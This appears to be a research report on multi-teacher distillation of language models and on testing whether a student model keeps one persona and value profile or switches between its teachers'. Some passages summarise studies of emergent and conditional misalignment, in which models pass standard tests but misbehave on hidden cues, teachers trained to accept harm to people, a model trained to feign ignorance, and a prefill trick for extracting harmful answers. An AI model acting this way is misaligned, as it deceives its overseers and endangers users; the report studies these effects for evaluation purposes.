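# Testing whether a language model distilled from several teachers has one stable persona and set of values

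## How a student learns from several teachers

Knowledge distillation trains one language model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Its original purpose was to compress a large teacher into a smaller student that keeps much of the teacher's ability but costs less to run. In multi-teacher distillation, one student learns from two or more teachers.

Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) explains why leading laboratories have adopted multi-teacher distillation this year. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, can make a model strong in mathematics or programming, but the skill gained in one stage of training tends to fade in the next. So most of these laboratories now train a separate expert for each field and then distil them into one student.

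Developers do this to give the student the experts' abilities. Teachers can also differ in tone, in what they prioritize when interests conflict and in what they say about themselves, and the student may pick up these traits too. It may then behave as one character in every situation, or it may sound and judge like one teacher in some situations and like another in others. Which is more likely depends partly on how developers use the teachers' outputs to train the student.

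### Written answers and token probabilities

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each position, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and then picks one. A developer can therefore train a student on the tokens a teacher picks or on the probabilities it assigns.

The simpler way is to collect the teacher's written answers and train the student to predict them, as it would predict any other text. This requires only the answers, so it works even with a commercial model whose internals are closed. DeepSeek made its R1-Distill models this way, by training smaller Qwen and Llama models on reasoning that its R1 model wrote.

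The other way is to match the teacher's token probabilities. Suppose a teacher would begin a reply with "Sure" 60% of the time, with "Well" 30% of the time and with something else in the remaining cases. One written answer reveals one of these openings. The probabilities reveal all of them at once, including the openings that the teacher would almost never use. Training then reduces a measure of mismatch between the two models, usually a form of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the student gives token *v* the probability *p*(*v*) and the teacher gives it *q*(*v*), the version common in current work is

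D(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *p*(*v*) · log [*p*(*v*) / *q*(*v*)],

with the sum running over the vocabulary. It is zero when the two agree, and it grows quickly when the student favours tokens that the teacher considers unlikely.

The student and teacher can be compared on text written by either one. A student trained on a teacher's answers sees only passages that the teacher began, but in use it has to continue its own text, including its mistakes. *Beyond Domain-Routed Supervision* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes on-policy distillation as the response to this mismatch. The student writes the answer and the teacher scores each token of it, so the student can be trained without seeing any text the teacher wrote.

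### Which teacher supervises which prompt

With several teachers, the developer also has to decide how to divide the supervision among them. *Contrastive On-Policy Distillation via Dual-Branch Supervision* (2026) divides current on-policy methods into routing, where each question goes to the teacher for its field, and aggregation, where several teachers supervise the same text. Random assignment, where chance picks the teacher for each prompt, fits neither category, but it is the natural comparison for testing how routing affects a student's character.

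*MOPD-Router* (2026) lists MiMo-V2-Flash, GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K3 and Nemotron-Cascade 2 among the models whose developers have adopted multi-teacher on-policy distillation. GLM-5 fits less well because, according to Hugging Face, its teacher is an earlier version of the model itself. Most implementations route by subject, choosing the teacher from a label for the prompt's field, according to *MOPD-Router*. Routing can pass on ability well. In *MOPD* (2026), the study of the method behind MiMo-V2-Flash, a student based on Qwen3-30B-A3B closed 91–95% of the gap to its teachers in every field.

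*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes distilling more than ten experts into one student by minimising a weighted sum of divergences, Σ *w*ᵢ · D(student ‖ expert *i*). The engineers intend the student to follow the mathematics expert on mathematics and the coding expert on programming, and they sort the training samples by teacher. This looks much more like routing each sample to one expert than having every expert score every answer, as the formula literally implies.

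*The Whole Is Greater Than the Sum of Its Parts* (Cui, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of aggregation. Several teachers write out their reasoning on the same question, and the training weights each teacher separately for each question. A teacher gets more weight when its reasoning makes the correct answer more probable under the student model and when it resembles the other teachers' reasoning, and less weight when the text is hard for the student to predict.

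A small invented example illustrates how these arrangements affect a student's manner. A developer has 1,000 prompts, 500 on mathematics and 500 asking for personal advice. Teacher A is curt, while Teacher B is warm and often ends its replies with a question.

| Assignment | 500 mathematics prompts | 500 advice prompts |
|---|---|---|
| By subject | A supervises all | B supervises all |
| At random | A about 250, B about 250 | A about 250, B about 250 |
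| Joint scoring | A and B score all | A and B score all |

Assignment by subject gives the student 500 curt answers and 500 warm ones, and random assignment gives it the same totals on average. But under subject assignment every curt answer follows a mathematics prompt, so the topic alone predicts the manner, and carries one bit of information about it. Because training rewards good prediction, it pushes the student to be curt about mathematics and warm about advice. Under random assignment each topic comes with about 250 curt answers, give or take 11 or so by chance, so the topic carries almost no information about the manner.

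Assigning teachers by subject also leaves gaps. The student never sees teacher A comfort anyone, and its training doesn't determine how it should answer a question about tenancy law. If its answer is curt, it has applied A's manner to a new subject, which the developer could not have predicted from the training data.

Joint scoring also removes the tie to topic, but it pulls the student towards a different result. Suppose B opens an answer with a word of sympathy 90% of the time and A does so 1% of the time. A student that perfectly fitted a random pool of their written answers would do it 45.5% of the time, the plain average. With joint scoring at equal weights and the divergence given above, the best-fitting student gives each opening a probability proportional to the square root of the product of the teachers' probabilities, so it would open with sympathy about 23% of the time. A habit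 that one teacher strongly disfavours is therefore rarer than it would be with pooling. Real students only approximate these results, and the percentages don't show whether a student keeps to one manner through a whole answer (random switching) or combines the two within it (blending).

### Persona, values and identity claims

A student might take over more than a teacher's manner. The broadest term for what it might take over is persona, the pattern of tone, self-description, traits and judgements that a model shows across its answers. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates tone with two replies that give much the same practical advice to a user panicking about a presentation the next day. One model replies that the user will be fine and should stop overthinking it. Another first acknowledges that the situation sounds stressful, then suggests one quick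 practice run.

Values concern what a model puts first when goals conflict, such as whether it will accept some risk to people to meet a business target. A model's value profile is the relative weight it gives to different values, scored from its answers or choices. An identity claim is what the model says about its own name, maker or model family.

A persona reflects both values and identity claims, but a student may inherit them separately. It could have teacher A's curt tone and teacher B's caution about harm, yet call itself by a third model's name because its training data contained a stray self-introduction with that name. A developer might also later train the student to stop using the name without changing its tone.

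Some experimental evidence for separate inheritance comes from students with a single teacher. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) trained two versions of Qwen3-32B on the same 22 scenarios, one to accept harm to people for the sake of an operational goal and the other to avoid it. Both versions then answered ordinary science and reasoning questions. Tang and Yen kept only the questions that every version of the teacher could answer correctly, and used the correct answers to train smaller students built on different base models from the teachers'. The students' training data contained no harmful requests or refusals.

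The students took on their teachers' priorities. In a test that sets an operational goal against human safety, a Qwen2.5-7B student avoided the harmful option in 58.7% of cases after learning from the harm-avoiding teacher, and in 31.0% after learning from the harm-accepting one. For a Granite-4.1-8B student, the figures were 51.5% and 28.1%. The effect was weaker with teachers built from a Mistral model, and with one student it nearly vanished. But on two benchmarks that measure compliance with harmful requests, the students did not differ consistently by teacher, so a student can learn one part of a teacher's safety behavior without the rest.

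Tang and Yen repeated the experiment on-policy, with the teacher only scoring text that the student had written. The gap shrank but remained, at 35.8% against 28.4% for the Qwen student and 42.5% against 33.4% for the Granite student. Assigning the 1,000 prompts to teachers by subject may therefore not confine teacher A's values to mathematics. A student can learn a priority from worked solutions and apply it to a decision about people's safety, and it might do the same when giving advice. The experiment had only one teacher, so it can't show whether a second teacher that handles advice would override that priority.

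### Conflict between teachers

One would expect conflict between teachers to cause trouble in training. Gao, Chi and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Open-MOPD*. They trained three teachers, for mathematics, code and instruction following, from the same fine-tuned version of a small open model, SmolLM3-3B, and distilled them into one student with routing by subject. The student performed worse than separate students that each had one teacher. To test whether conflict caused this, they had all three teachers score every token the student wrote, and they defined disagreement at a token as the highest of the three log-probabilities minus the lowest.

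The average disagreement was 0.126 nat (the unit for natural logarithms), meaning the most favourable teacher typically gave the student's token a probability only about 13% higher than the least favourable one did. Only 0.62% of tokens exceeded 1 nat, where one teacher's probability is about 2.7 times another's, though the share was 3.9% on instruction following. When Gao and colleagues dropped the most disputed tokens from training, the student's overall score fell by 0.5 to 0.75 points, so training on them apparently helped. They concluded that disagreement, measured this way, was unlikely to be the main bottleneck.

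They found a more mundane cause in the length of the answers. Instruction-following prompts made up 20% of the total, but their answers averaged about 400 tokens, against some 10,500 for mathematics and code. Since every token counted equally in training, instruction following received only about 1% of the weight. With rebalancing and two further corrections, the student achieved 83.4% of the possible improvement, up from 35.6%. The same arithmetic applies to character. If teacher A's solutions are 10,500 tokens long and teacher B's advice is 400, an even split of the 1,000 prompts leaves B with less than 4% of the training signal.

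Tian and colleagues found that conflict during training depends on which fields are combined. Mathematics and code combined well, much as in Open-MOPD. But when medicine was trained jointly with either of them, the updates for the two fields opposed each other in a large share of the network's layers, and the student scored lower on medicine than one taught by the medical teacher alone. Because they measured conflict in the updates to the student's weights, their result is compatible with a small average disagreement over tokens.

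An average can also hide a few tokens with large effects. Shen, Chen and Mao (2026) give the clearest case in *Behavior Leverage Imbalance in Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*. They trained one teacher to call software tools and another to answer directly, both from Qwen3.5-9B, and sent each training example to the appropriate teacher. The student called tools on 91.4% of the prompts that needed them, up from 68.5% for the base model. But it also called tools on 13.7% of the prompts that needed only a direct answer, compared with 7.2% for the base model and 4.9% for a model trained directly on the mixed examples.

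Going by the overall training figures, the direct-answer teacher should have had more influence on the student. The tool-call examples supplied fewer tokens than the direct answers and showed a smaller average divergence per token. Shen and colleagues argued that the position of a divergence matters as well as its size. The token that opens a tool call commits the model to everything that follows, whereas a correction in the middle of an ordinary sentence changes little beyond a phrase.

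A later version of the work, *When Top-K Misses the Decision*, repeated the runs with three random seeds, found a similar rate of unneeded calls (14.2%) and identified one cause. The training compared student and teacher only on the 32 tokens the teacher rated most likely. On prompts that called for a direct answer, the teacher could rate the tool-call token too unlikely to make the list, and the student then received no direct correction for rating it too highly. Putting the token back cut unneeded calls to 3.7%, though recall of necessary calls also fell, to 79.1%. Adding a different token of similar probability had almost no effect. *DeepSeek-V4* compares the full vocabulary, which avoids this omission.

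The point about position may also apply to persona, since an opening such as "I'm sorry to hear that" commits a model to a certain manner. Tang and Yen's results offer some support for this. Their two teachers would have chosen different next tokens at only about 2% of positions, yet leaving those positions out of training closed 59% of the gap in harm avoidance for the Granite student and 29% for the Qwen student. Low average disagreement between two teachers is therefore weak evidence that they will give a student the same character.

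The studies of conflict in training with several teachers did not measure character. Gao and colleagues scored mathematics, programming and instruction following, Tian and colleagues scored mathematics, code and medicine, and Shen and colleagues scored decisions about tools. A student could do well on all of these with one persona or with several. The teachers in Open-MOPD and in the tool-call study were also closely related models, so there was little reason to expect them to differ in tone. Hugging Face notes that teachers are usually versions of the same base model, and the experiments in *MOPD* suggest that a common origin is critical for stable training. A developer might also pool written answers from different companies' models, which could disagree far more. Shen and colleagues name refusal against helpfulness as a pairing still to be tested, which would be much closer to a question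 of values than tool calls are.

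## What counts as blending, switching or adaptation

Before testing whether a student has one persona or several, a tester has to say what each would look like in the student's answers. Curt teacher A and warm teacher B from the earlier example can illustrate the possibilities.

### The possible outcomes

In blending, each answer shows traits that lie between the teachers' or combine them, in a similar way across contexts. The student might be friendly but brief about everything. In random switching, the student follows different teachers in different samples from the same prompt. Someone who asks the same question about a job offer in two new conversations could get three blunt lines in one and a sympathetic page in the other. In context-triggered switching, features of the prompt or conversation, such as the topic, language, layout or a stray phrase, determine which teacher the student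 behaves like.

One teacher can also dominate, so the student behaves like A almost everywhere. This could easily happen if A's long solutions supply most of the training signal. Or the student can return to the habits it had before it learned from either teacher. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes an extreme case. Given a query that consisted only of the word "prompt" in curly brackets, Claude Opus 4.5 stopped answering as an assistant and continued what looked like a computer program, as a model without assistant training might. A distilled student would more likely fall back on the tone of an earlier round of assistant training.

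Adaptation is one character adjusting its manner to the situation without taking on a particular teacher's unrelated habits. It is the hardest outcome to distinguish from context-triggered switching, because manner changes with context in both. The outcomes can coexist. For example, a student could blend its teachers' tones and still switch between their names when a user asks who made it.

### What training on pooled answers rewards

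Suppose a developer pools the written answers of A and B and trains the student to predict them. The following derivation of what this rewards is original, but it needs only standard probability theory. Let *w*_A(*x*) be the share of the answers to prompt *x* that came from A, and *w*_B(*x*) the share from B. Let A(*y* | *x*) be the probability that A would write the complete answer *y*. Training lowers the average of −log *p*(*y* | *x*) over the pool, where *p* is the student's probability, and that average is lowest when

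*p*(*y* | *x*) = *w*_A(*x*) · A(*y* | *x*) + *w*_B(*x*) · B(*y* | *x*).

The best-fitting student produces a weighted mixture of its teachers' whole answers. With equal shares, half of its answers follow teacher A from beginning to end, and the other half follow teacher B. So when the developer assigns teachers to prompts at random, the ideal result of pooling is random switching, and blending is a departure from it. When the developer assigns teachers by subject, one share is 1 and the other is 0 for each prompt, so the ideal result is context-triggered switching. The mixture formula doesn't determine the ideal result for prompts unlike any in the pool.

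A student has no separate step in which it picks a teacher, since it only ever picks the next token. But the same formula, rewritten for one token at a time, has a term that does this job:

*p*(next token) = P(A | text so far) · A(next token) + P(B | text so far) · B(next token).

P(A | text so far) is the probability that the text comes from teacher A, given the prompt and the tokens already written. It starts at A's share of the pool. By Bayes' rule, each new token multiplies the odds of A against B by the probability A assigned to that token divided by the probability B assigned to it.

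Suppose two teachers, A and B, are equally likely at the start, and every token written is 1.2 times as probable under A as under B. After 10 tokens the odds in favor of A are 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2 to 1, so A's probability is about 86%. After 20 tokens the odds are about 38 to 1 and the probability is 97%. From then on the student writes almost exactly as A would, even though each token was only weak evidence for A.

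In practice, the evidence is spread less evenly across tokens. Gao and colleagues found that teachers disagree strongly, by more than 1 nat, at very few tokens, but one such token shifts the odds as much as five or six tokens at 1.2 to 1. In the earlier example, the opening word of sympathy has a probability of 90% under B and 1% under A, so that word alone moves even odds to 90 to 1 in B's favour. A student's first few words may therefore determine its manner for the whole reply.

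Work on personas has used similar mathematics. *PICLe* (2024) writes a language model's output as a mixture of latent personas whose weights depend on the prompt. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) proves that when one component of a mixture gives a prompt a much higher probability than the other does, the model's continuation approaches that component's. Both papers are about prompts, but a student's own earlier words affect the calculation in the same way. *R²A* (2026) likewise divides behaviour into selecting a persona state and carrying it out, and notes that these need not be separate modules inside the model.

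### Averaging the teachers at every token

If both teachers score every token with fixed weights, the target becomes an average of their probabilities. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) proves that, for the Kullback–Leibler divergence with the teacher's probabilities first, the weighted sum of the divergences from several teachers equals the divergence from their weighted average, plus a term that training cannot change. The paper applies this to a single question in several formats, but the algebra holds for any set of teachers. Minimising the sum therefore pulls the student towards the weighted arithmetic mean of the teachers' probabilities. With the student's probabilities first, as is common in current work, it pulls the student towards a geometric mean. In both cases, the weights stay the same throughout the answer, even if its opening closely resembles one teacher.

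In an answer with ten places where the writer can use either a contraction or the full form, teacher A might contract 90% of the time and teacher B 10%, choosing independently at each place. The student that best fits their pooled answers usually writes about nine contractions or about one. A student that matches the teachers' average has a 50% chance of contracting at each place. Both students average five contractions per answer, but only about 7% of the first student's answers contain between three and seven, compared with about 89% of the second's.

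Developers use both fixed weights and routing. *X-Token* (2026) tried giving more weight to more confident teachers but found that fixed weights worked best. *M3OPD-Reasoner* (2026) routes each prompt to a teacher by field. Gao and colleagues also tried a hybrid, which averaged the log-probabilities of all three teachers where they roughly agreed and used only the routed teacher's where they disagreed by more than 1 nat. If the teachers differed in character, this hybrid would average them on the words they share and follow a single teacher on the words that distinguish them.

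Real students depart from both ideals for several reasons. To reproduce whole answers from a pool, a student has to learn which habits go together, for example that a contraction in the first line predicts a bulleted list in the fourth paragraph. If it learns only how often each habit occurs, it will blend them. The student also uses the same weights for every prompt, so what it learns on one subject affects others, as when Tang and Yen's single-teacher students carried priorities from science questions into decisions about safety. It also starts with its own habits, which training may only partly replace.

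Sampling temperature also affects the results. At temperature zero, a model always picks the most likely next token. If teacher A supplied 55% of the training answers and the two teachers always open differently, a perfectly fitted student at temperature zero will open like A every time. A will appear dominant, even though the student gives B's opening a probability of 45%. A tester should therefore sample at temperature 1 as well as at the setting users will encounter.

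### Why average scores mislead

Suppose judges rate each answer for warmth. Teacher A's answers average 3 and teacher B's average 7, both with a standard deviation of 1. A student that averages 5 might be a blend, or it might follow A half the time and B the other half.

The variance distinguishes these cases. A blended student with the same spread as the teachers has a variance of 1. A student that switches evenly between the teachers has that spread around each teacher's mean, and each of those means lies 2 points from the overall mean, so its variance is 1 + 2² = 5.

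To see whether the context decides which teacher appears, a tester can split the variance into two parts:

total variance = average variance within contexts + variance of the context means.

The table gives the expected values for two equally common contexts, assuming the student's earlier habits had a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1.

| Outcome | Mean | Total variance | Within contexts | Between contexts |
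|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blending | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Random switching | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Context-triggered switching | 5 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Dominance by A | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Return to earlier habits | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If context fully determines which teacher the student follows, 80% of the variance lies between contexts. That share falls quickly when context only makes one teacher more likely. A student that follows teacher A in 80% of its mathematics answers and 20% of its advice has means of 3.8 for mathematics and 6.2 for advice. The variance between contexts is then 1.44, only 29% of the total, although the topic strongly affects which teacher the student follows.

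Blending and a return to earlier habits produce identical rows of scores, so a tester also needs the student's scores from before distillation. If the student's warmth scores already averaged 5 then, warmth can't distinguish the two, and the tester needs a trait on which the student's earlier score fell outside the range between the teachers' scores.

Sorting the answers by the wrong feature can make switching look random. If the layout of the prompt triggers the switch but the tester sorts by topic, the variance falls within topics. Such triggers are plausible. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, found that models pick up accidental correlations from separate batches of training data and, for example, reject true facts when a question has a certain format. Sampling exactly the same prompt repeatedly avoids the problem, because no feature of the prompt can explain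 differences between the answers.

Those differences still need a baseline, since fine-tuning alone can make repeated answers less stable. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned four models on insecure code and, separately, on secure code. Each version answered 30 questionnaire items ten times while playing each of 100 characters. Robustness, the inverse of the average standard deviation across repeats, fell by 75% after training on insecure code and by 60% after training on secure code. The experiment didn't involve several teachers, so the instability had some other cause. A control student with one teacher and otherwise identical training would show how much spread to expect without switching.

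### Looking for two groups of answers

Variance measures the spread of the scores but not the shape of their distribution. A student with one very changeable manner could also have a variance of 5, so a tester should check whether the scores form two groups.

The dip test checks whether data have more than one peak. It finds the single-peaked distribution closest to the data and measures the largest gap between their cumulative curves. A gap too large to be chance suggests at least two peaks. But two groups of answers do not always make two peaks. Two equal-sized normal groups with the same spread do so only if their means are more than two standard deviations apart. This is because a normal curve bends downwards within one standard deviation of its mean and upwards beyond that, so the combined curve has a valley midway between the means when they are farther apart than this and a single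 peak there when they are closer.

Teachers that score 3 and 7 are four standard deviations apart, so the scores of a student that switches evenly between them have two clear peaks. If the teachers scored 4.2 and 5.8, the student's scores would have only one peak, so the dip test would not detect the switching even with more data.

A mixture model can detect closer groups. The tester fits two overlapping curves, estimating the mean, spread and size of each, and checks whether the improvement over a single curve justifies the extra parameters. The method assumes each group is normally distributed, so one lopsided group can look like two. When the teachers are available, the tester can avoid some of this guesswork by measuring their scores directly and estimating only what mix of their distributions best reproduces the student's. If no mix fits, the student isn't simply switching between the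 two teachers.

Two peaks in a model's ratings can also have causes other than two teachers. Whole-number ratings produce artificial peaks, which can distort the dip test's result. Fine-tuning can push answers to the ends of a scale. In Costa and Vicente's experiment, GPT-4o gave the lowest or highest rating in 19% of its answers before fine-tuning, 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code.

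### Yes-or-no questions

With yes-or-no questions, the variance of single answers depends only on how often the student says yes, so it doesn't help distinguish switching from blending. Suppose teacher A says yes to a question 90% of the time and teacher B 10%. A student that switches evenly between them says yes half the time, and so does one that blends them equally. The variance is 0.25 in both cases. Repeating the question in new conversations only gives a more precise estimate of the 50%.

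Asking a second question in the same conversation can distinguish them. Assume that the teachers have the same 90% and 10% rates on it, that the switching student follows the same teacher for the whole conversation, and that the two answers are otherwise independent.

| Student | Both yes | Both no | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random switching | 41% | 41% | 18% |
| Blending | 25% | 25% | 50% |

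The two answers agree in 82% of conversations with the switching student and in 50% with the blending one. If the tester asks the questions in separate conversations, the switching student picks a teacher afresh each time and the difference disappears. On yes-or-no questions, a tester can therefore detect random switching only by comparing answers from the same conversation. This argument is original and has an important confound.

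Language models tend to stay consistent with what they have already written. Marks and colleagues note that a common way to get a harmful answer is to begin the model's reply with a cheerful acceptance, so that helping is the only consistent way to continue. A student model with a single persona but no settled answer might therefore answer yes to the second question only because it answered yes to the first.

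Writing the first answer into the conversation on the student's behalf doesn't separate the two causes, because for a student that follows the mixture formula, a planted answer also shifts the odds on which teacher is speaking. A better test uses two unrelated questions on which the teachers lean in opposite directions. If A usually says yes to the first and no to the second, and B the reverse, random switching produces one yes and one no in 82% of conversations. A habit of repeating the first answer makes this result rarer. Using several question pairs, some with matching leanings and some with opposite ones, also guards against a habit of alternating.

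If the student was trained only on single exchanges, it may not behave like the same teacher over several turns. The tester can then put both questions in one message.

### Adapting to a situation or switching teacher

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as something whose values must be consistent but whose behavior can vary with the situation. Persona and situation together should predict what it does. For example, an adviser might be gentle with someone whose father has died and brisk with someone who wants to know which form to file, and few people would say that this adviser has two characters.

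Being able to predict a student's behavior from the situation doesn't rule out switching. A student that imitates teacher A when discussing paperwork and teacher B when discussing grief is as predictable as one that adapts a single persona. Requiring consistent values across situations rules out more cases of switching, but two teachers may share their values and differ in everything else, so a student could switch between their personas while its values stay the same.

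Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026) found in *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* that people do vary their advice in this way. For 1,280 situations from 14 contexts, they compared human replies selected by Reddit communities to replies from GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. A model judge scored each reply on whether it soothed or challenged the person, and on whether it supported their own judgement and a realistic view of the situation. The researchers used these scores to sort the replies into five advisory personas. The "Healer" comforts and the "Stoic" challenges, both constructively. The "Enabler" and the "Doomer" are their unconstructive counterparts, and the "Technician" gives neutral practical help.

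The judge classed 46.2% of the human replies as Healer, and the mix of personas in those replies changed with the context. For the three models, the Healer share was between 91.3% and 99.8%. Kumar and colleagues also calculated an effective number of personas, which is 1 if every reply has the same persona and 5 if all five are equally common. It was 3.87 for the human replies and between 1.01 and 1.45 for the models. Using a different judge changed the size of the gap between the human and model replies, but not its direction.

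Kumar and colleagues use "persona" for the stance of a single reply and distinguish it from an assistant's lasting identity. A change from Healer to Technician is therefore a change of manner, which one adaptable character could make. The human figures can't show that any one adviser adapts, because they pool replies from many people, and different communities may favour different kinds of people. The models' figures don't show that each model has a stable set of values either, but they suggest that warmth in advice would be a poor way to tell these three models apart if they were teachers.

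The study also includes something close to distillation from many teachers, with people as the teachers. When Kumar and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model to imitate human replies, its effective number of personas rose from 2.33 to between 4.08 and 4.40, compared with 4.08 for the people it imitated. But the persona in its reply often differed from the persona in the human reply to the same situation. On a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the imitating models reached about 0.21, up from 0.08. They reproduced the variety of people's replies much better than they matched replies to situations, roughly as a mixture with a weak link to context would. Two people answering the same post would often disagree too, so perfect agreement is too strict a standard. Raters also ranked the imitating models above the original in only about a quarter of rankings, so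 variety alone does not show good adaptation.

A more useful criterion is whether several unrelated habits change together. This is an original proposal and still needs testing on students whose teachers are known. If a student becomes gentler, writes longer sentences and drops its bullet points when the user is grieving, the situation explains all three changes. Suppose it also starts rounding numbers differently, changes its usual example names and names B's developer as its own. Grief doesn't explain these changes, but they make sense if B has all three habits and A has none.

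To apply the criterion, a tester looks for habits that clearly differ between the teachers, then excludes any that the situation gives the student a reason to change. The remaining habits should not follow from one another. If they shift together towards the same teacher, the student is probably switching. If only the student's manner changes, adaptation is more likely.

Combining habits also makes a switch easier to detect. If the teachers are 1.6 standard deviations apart on each of three habits, no habit alone will show two peaks. If the habits vary independently within each teacher's answers, the sum of the three standardised scores will show two peaks, because the teachers are 1.6 × √3, or about 2.8, standard deviations apart on it. The sum would not show two peaks if the student picked a teacher separately for each habit.

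*Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) uses a similar design to test models that play simulated users. It gives the model a character with a high or low preference for risk, then asks it to choose between sales regions, where risk should matter, and between phone case colours, where it shouldn't. The test needs both questions, because a model that ignored the character description would also leave its colour choice unchanged. For a distilled student, the equivalent is to check that its manner changes in response to grief and that an unrelated habit does not.

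The criterion can produce both false positives and false negatives. Habits often go together in human writing, so a single character may shift several at once without any influence from a particular teacher. Arbitrary habits, such as a favourite example name, are therefore better evidence than common ones. A student may also learn only part of a teacher's character, as Tang and Yen's student models did when they took on priorities about harm without a consistent change in how they handled harmful requests. A real switch might then change only one habit.

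A model's persona can also drift during a conversation, which is neither adaptation nor switching. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes a conversation between Llama 3.3 70B and a simulated user in emotional distress, in which the model's internal state drifted away from that of its usual assistant character. If a student's tone changes over a long conversation, the tester should check whether it has moved towards one of the teachers or only away from its starting point before calling this switching.

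### One persona or several conditional ones

How likely a student is to switch depends partly on how models represent characters. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic propose the persona selection model, in which a language model learns to simulate many characters while training on a large body of text, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. In this account, each training example shifts weight toward characters that would have given the example's answer and away from those that wouldn't.

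Much of the evidence for this account comes from narrow training that had surprisingly broad effects. Models trained to write insecure code also expressed a desire to harm people, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Models trained to use outdated names for birds also claimed that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the late nineteenth century. Both effects make sense if training changed the model's picture of who was speaking. When researchers had the user explicitly request insecure code in the prompts, the broad effect disappeared from standard tests, since the same code no longer implied bad intentions. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), even third-person stories about human characters changed the Assistant's traits.

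If the account is extended to two teachers, which is this report's own step, the student should be more likely to learn a single adaptable persona where one is plausible. Many people are curt about arithmetic and kind to the bereaved, so one such character could explain both teachers' answers. It is harder to imagine a character who accepts a risk to people in one answer and refuses it in the next when nothing in the situation explains the change. The student might then retain two characters or produce an incoherent one. Marks and colleagues give an example that may resemble the incoherent case. When a user asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect, then that it was correct, and apologised. Their best guess is that the model was trying to combine contradictory beliefs about the Assistant.

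They also consider that training might build a simple mechanism for choosing between characters. Suppose a model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. If a developer trains the model to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics, it could learn to play an Alice who lies. It could also learn to play Bob when the Olympics come up and Alice the rest of the time, so that neither character lies. This is context-triggered switching, but a user who asked only about the Olympics would find it hard to distinguish from lying.

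In the LessWrong discussion of *the persona selection model*, one commenter objected that the account could have explained the opposite results equally well. Most people who write insecure code are careless rather than malicious, the commenter argued, so a model that stayed friendly after training on such code would also have seemed to confirm the account. The reply was that the training examples looked deliberately harmful, and that nobody could plausibly have explained the opposite result for the bird names. The commenter disputed the first point but admitted that the bird names were harder to explain away. For distillation too, an account that permits one adaptable persona, two alternating ones or an incoherent mixture is useful to a tester only if it predicts in advance which will appear.

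The rival idea is that models learn conditional personas, each tied to certain cues. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained models on mixtures of harmful and harmless examples. The models passed standard tests but misbehaved when a prompt resembled the harmful part of the data. The researchers conclude that such models have completely different personas depending on cues that look insignificant. Murray and colleagues' finding about separate batches of data supports this, and answers from two teachers resemble such batches, especially if each teacher covers its own subjects. But the effect could be weaker with ordinary teachers, because two well-behaved assistants differ much less than harmful and harmless answers do. The persona selection model can also fit the result, either through the choosing mechanism or through a single character who behaves badly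 only under certain conditions.

A prompt that combines subjects taught by different teachers would help distinguish adaptation from switching. Suppose A supervised all the arithmetic and B all the advice, and a grieving user asks how to split the cost of a funeral between four siblings. A student with a single adaptable persona should do the sum gently, whereas one with conditional personas might react to the sum and answer as A, with A's curtness and its unrelated habits. Another commenter on LessWrong drew a similar distinction for models that have to follow different rules in different contexts. Failures should look like poor judgement if one character decides which rules apply, but like dropped rules if the choice is procedural, however coherent the character seems.

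Costa and Vicente propose a third account, in which harmful fine-tuning also damages the model's ability to keep characters distinct and consistent. When repeated answers to the same item differed, they differed by only one point on the scale in 67–71% of cases after training on secure code. After training on insecure code, they differed by two points or more in 49–74% of cases. A student with this damage could give erratic answers that resemble neither teacher's, and a tester who looked only at the variance would mistake them for random switching.

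## Working out which teacher an answer resembles

A student's answers can change between contexts or samples without becoming more like any teacher's, for example because the student is adapting to the situation. To claim that the student switches towards teacher A, a tester has to show that the changed answers are closer to A's than the student's other answers are, and closer to A's than to B's. This requires measuring how closely the answers resemble each teacher's.

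Teacher attribution means estimating which candidate teacher a student model learned from, or which one the student or a single answer most resembles. Researchers have mostly developed it to find out whether a company trained its model on a competitor's outputs, so they attribute whole students. Attributing a single answer is harder because errors can't average out as they do over 200 answers.

### Words, sentence structure and their limits

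Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues introduced the problem for language models in *Who Taught You That?* (2025). They trained copies of GPT-2, a small older model, each on answers from one of five open models, and tried to identify the teacher from the student's text. The obvious measures failed. A classifier given only the similarity between the student's and the teachers' texts performed close to chance, and checking which teacher gave the student's text the highest probability was no more reliable. Gemma, for instance, gave a low probability to film-review summaries written by its own student.

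Sentence structure was more informative. Wadhwa and colleagues replaced each word with its part of speech, so that "the old house" and "a red car" both become determiner, adjective, noun. They trained a classifier to recognise the teachers from their 50 most common sequences of four parts of speech, then applied it to the students' texts. It identified the correct teacher 51–71% of the time, depending on the dataset, compared with 20% for guessing. Short sequences of words did almost as well, at 44–68%.

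That is good evidence that students pick up their teachers' syntax, but it is too inaccurate to detect switches, because a student with only one teacher would appear to follow a different one in 29–49% of its answers.

### How much better the student predicts each teacher

Raw likelihood misleads because some text is easy for almost any model to predict. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, correct for this by comparing the student with an earlier checkpoint, ideally the same model just before distillation. They put the same prompts to every candidate teacher and measure how well both models predict the answers. For a teacher's answer *y* to prompt *x*, the score is

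*f* = ℓ_R(*y* | *x*) − ℓ_S(*y* | *x*),

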